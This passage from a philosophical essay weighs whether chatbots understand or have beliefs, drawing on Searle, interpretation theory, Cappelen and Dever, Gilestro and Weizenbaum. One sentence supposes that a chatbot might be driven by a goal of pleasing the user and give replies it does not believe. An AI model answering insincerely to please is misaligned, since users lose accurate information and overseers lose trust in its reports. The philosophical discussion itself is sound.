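2. Beliefs and desires are the best explanation of how some chatbots behave.
3. Those chatbots therefore have beliefs and desires, whatever happens inside them.

To understand coffee, on this approach, would be to have enough true beliefs about coffee and to use the word accordingly.

Critics object that this view attributes minds to too many things. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and answers that a theory with this result must be false. Interpretation theorists can reply that attributing beliefs to a thermostat barely helps us predict it, while a chatbot would be very hard to predict without attributing beliefs to it. Block's lookup machine is a more serious problem for interpretation theorists, because it would be as easy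 to interpret as a person. They must either accept that it understands or add a condition about what happens inside the machine.

For real chatbots, the second premise is the more doubtful one. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to it, because a small change in a prompt can make a chatbot behave quite differently, and it is hard to see a single set of goals behind that behaviour. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the different replies, some of which the model wouldn't believe. They also see coding agents as evidence for beliefs and desires, since these systems make plans, test their work and try again when something fails. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and the researchers leave the question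 open.

On this view, failures matter by degree, and inconsistent answers count against the chatbot more than wrong ones. An interpreter can easily explain the sugar cube answer Ruth got by supposing the chatbot had a false belief about the riddle. Its line-by-line defence also fits this explanation, because someone who believed the answer would defend it. But if the chatbot said "a sugar cube", then "a coffee bean" when Ruth changed a comma, then "a sugar cube" again, no set of beliefs would explain its answers well.

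Daniel has been interpreting the chatbot for five months, so his practice seems to matter more on this approach than on any other. It could be evidence that the chatbot understands him, or it could be part of what makes up that understanding. But if it were part of the understanding, DOCTOR would have understood a user for only as long as the user felt understood, which is absurd.

Interpretation theorists can avoid this, because they require only that a system *can* be interpreted successfully, whether or not anyone does. Similarly, perhaps a tomato is red because it would look red to ordinary people in daylight, but it doesn't become red when Daniel looks at it, and he could be wrong about its colour in bad light. His practice of interpreting the chatbot is therefore evidence that it can be interpreted successfully, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well his interpretation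 has predicted the replies. He has a good record if he often thought "it will realise that I'm worried about the money" and it did, but he has hardly tested his interpretation if he worked out afterwards what each reply must have meant.

How a whole community uses a word may also matter, because usage helps determine meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues compare "belief" with "plant". Biologists have decided that kelp is not a plant, but what people ordinarily call plants still helped settle which natural group the word should refer to. If millions of people sincerely say that chatbots know and believe things, that is some evidence about how broad those words are, but it isn't evidence that a particular chatbot understood Daniel on a given evening.

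### Cappelen and Dever's argument from answering

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a stronger conclusion in 2025. They don't begin with a theory of mind and ask whether chatbots satisfy it. As Millière and Buckner describe it, their argument begins with ordinary descriptions of what chatbots do:

1. We can reliably recognise acts such as answering a question or making a suggestion.
2. By the standards we use for people, chatbots perform these acts.
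3. Nobody can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make it an answer.
4. Chatbots therefore have beliefs and intentions, and the rest of the mental life that goes with them.

By this reasoning, Ruth's failed test supports the idea that the chatbot has a mind. "A sugar cube" is wrong, but a system with no mind couldn't have given even a wrong answer. Only replies that had nothing to do with the question would count against the idea. Daniel's case rests on the thousands of answers and suggestions he has received, and his attachment to the chatbot doesn't strengthen his case.

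The best reply is that "answer" has a weak sense and a strong one. Searle points out that people say a door "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell, without meaning that it knows anything as a person does. A calculator answers sums in a similarly weak sense. If chatbots answer questions only in the weak sense, the third premise is false, because a calculator needs no beliefs to answer sums. If "answer" is meant in the strong sense, critics will reject the second premise.

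Cappelen and Dever can point out that chatbots behave much more like people answering questions than calculators do. Chatbots can explain what they meant, correct a misunderstanding and admit that they don't know. That makes the strong sense more plausible, but the argument then depends on how well chatbots do these things, which still has to be tested. It also seems too generous to conclude that a system with some beliefs must have everything else in a human mind.

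### What "real understanding" would add

Some critics accept all the evidence about what a system does and how it works, and still deny that it *really* understands. Gilestro asks what the extra ingredient is supposed to be:

1. We should believe in something unobservable only if it would make a difference to what we observe or can explain.
2. "Real understanding", as these critics use the phrase, makes no such difference.
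3. We therefore have no reason to believe in it, or to mark a system down for lacking it.

Electrons and genes pass this test because their effects show up in many different experiments. Gilestro uses probability to explain the problem with "real understanding". If all possible evidence is equally likely whether or not chatbots have it, every likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so a critic who started out 95% sure that they lack it would still be 95% sure after a million tests.

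Imitation and understanding are often easy to tell apart. Gilestro, who studies insects, describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, the observers rolled whichever ball was closest, although they had seen the demonstrator move one farther away. Bees that were only copying should have moved the same ball as the demonstrator, so the observers had apparently learned what the task was for. This doesn't show that bees understand the task as we would, but the experiment could easily have found that they were only copying.

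Searle replied to arguments of this kind that the issue is what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. In his example, the man in the room understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones, even though his answers to both are equally good. Someone outside could detect this difference by asking him, in English, what a Chinese story was about, because he couldn't say. The whole system would answer the same question correctly if asked in Chinese. So the example doesn't show that understanding can be missing without any detectable effect.

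If a system passes every test, Gilestro's argument requires anyone who denies that it understands to name the missing property and say what evidence would reveal it. The argument doesn't prove that the system understands. The standard should be testable, apply equally to people, and be fixed before the results come in. Ruth could meet these conditions by deciding in advance that a system that understands coffee will notice when a recipe leaves out the water. She would then have to count a success in the chatbot's favor as well as a failure against it. Daniel's attachment would be evidence of understanding only to the extent that it was more likely with a chatbot that understood him, and in the earlier examples it was not much more likely.

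### Understanding for a purpose

All these arguments treat understanding as something a system either has or lacks. Weizenbaum, who had shown how little ELIZA needed in order to seem understanding, thought this was a mistake. In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum argues roughly as follows:

1. To understand someone completely, you would have to share their whole life experience.
2. Nobody does, yet people understand one another well enough.
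3. "Well enough" makes sense only in relation to some purpose.
4. When we say that a machine understands, we must therefore mean that it understands well enough for some purpose.

Whether a program can cope with a sentence depends on what the conversation is for. Weizenbaum gives an example using two of his own programs. The sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of the keywords in his arithmetic script, but the arithmetic program would reply that it didn't understand, while DOCTOR might manage a suitable response.

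This approach fits how people ordinarily speak. A pharmacist may understand a prescription without knowing how the drug works, and nobody would deny that she understands it unless her task required the chemistry. The approach also explains why the same failure can matter greatly to one person and not at all to another. Failing Ruth's riddle would be serious if she wanted help with riddles, but it shows very little about whether the chatbot understands an insurer's letter well enough for Daniel's sister to rely on its reply.

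If "understands" means only that a system serves its purpose, the standard is too weak, because an automatic door then understands people well enough to let them in. Searle would say that this is a different sense of the word, and that the purposes belong to the people who use the door. He is right that serving a purpose isn't enough. The purpose must also require the system to keep track of what the words are about. The insurer's letter meets this condition, because an appeal has to match the treatment, the dates and the terms of the policy.

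Daniel's purpose is less clear, which is partly why his attachment is so hard to interpret. If he wants somewhere to put his thoughts at the end of the day, a program could serve him for years while understanding very little. If he wants something that will notice when he contradicts himself about what the doctors said, the program has to follow the conversation.

### When to use the word

Millière and Buckner find a wide range of current views among philosophers on whether chatbots have beliefs. Some think any talk of a chatbot's beliefs mistakenly treats it as human, while others accept such talk as a useful pretence. Goldstein and Levinstein think models represent the world but are unsure whether they have full beliefs. David Chalmers proposes looking for states that resemble beliefs and desires without having all their human features. Cappelen and Dever go furthest in attributing beliefs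 to chatbots. Millière and Buckner argue that much of the disagreement comes from often unstated assumptions about meaning and minds that people held before they looked at any chatbot.

They also describe conditions that many theories of representation share. An internal state represents something if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to guide what it does. The state must also be capable of being wrong, which usually depends on what evolution, training or a designer shaped it to do. The Othello model meets the first two conditions for the squares of its board. Researchers can check whether a chatbot meets the same conditions for coffee, or for the details of Daniel's father's illness, by finding the relevant internal states and changing them.

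These conditions won't satisfy Searle, who would still ask what makes any of those states mean something to the system. But his argument doesn't show that they mean nothing to it, and his standard doesn't help people decide which programs to trust with which tasks. For everyday use, it is reasonable to say that a chatbot understands something when the speaker can say what it understands and for what purpose, handling words alone can't serve that purpose, and the chatbot has succeeded where a system without that understanding would probably have failed.

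By that standard, Daniel's sister can say the chatbot understands the insurer's letters if its appeals answer the particular reasons for each refusal and keep doing so when the insurer changes its argument. Daniel can say it understood what he meant by "doing better" if it asked about the pain before he mentioned it. He can't yet say it understands what losing his father would mean to him. The chatbot has written many kind sentences about that, but it could have written nearly all of them to someone else.
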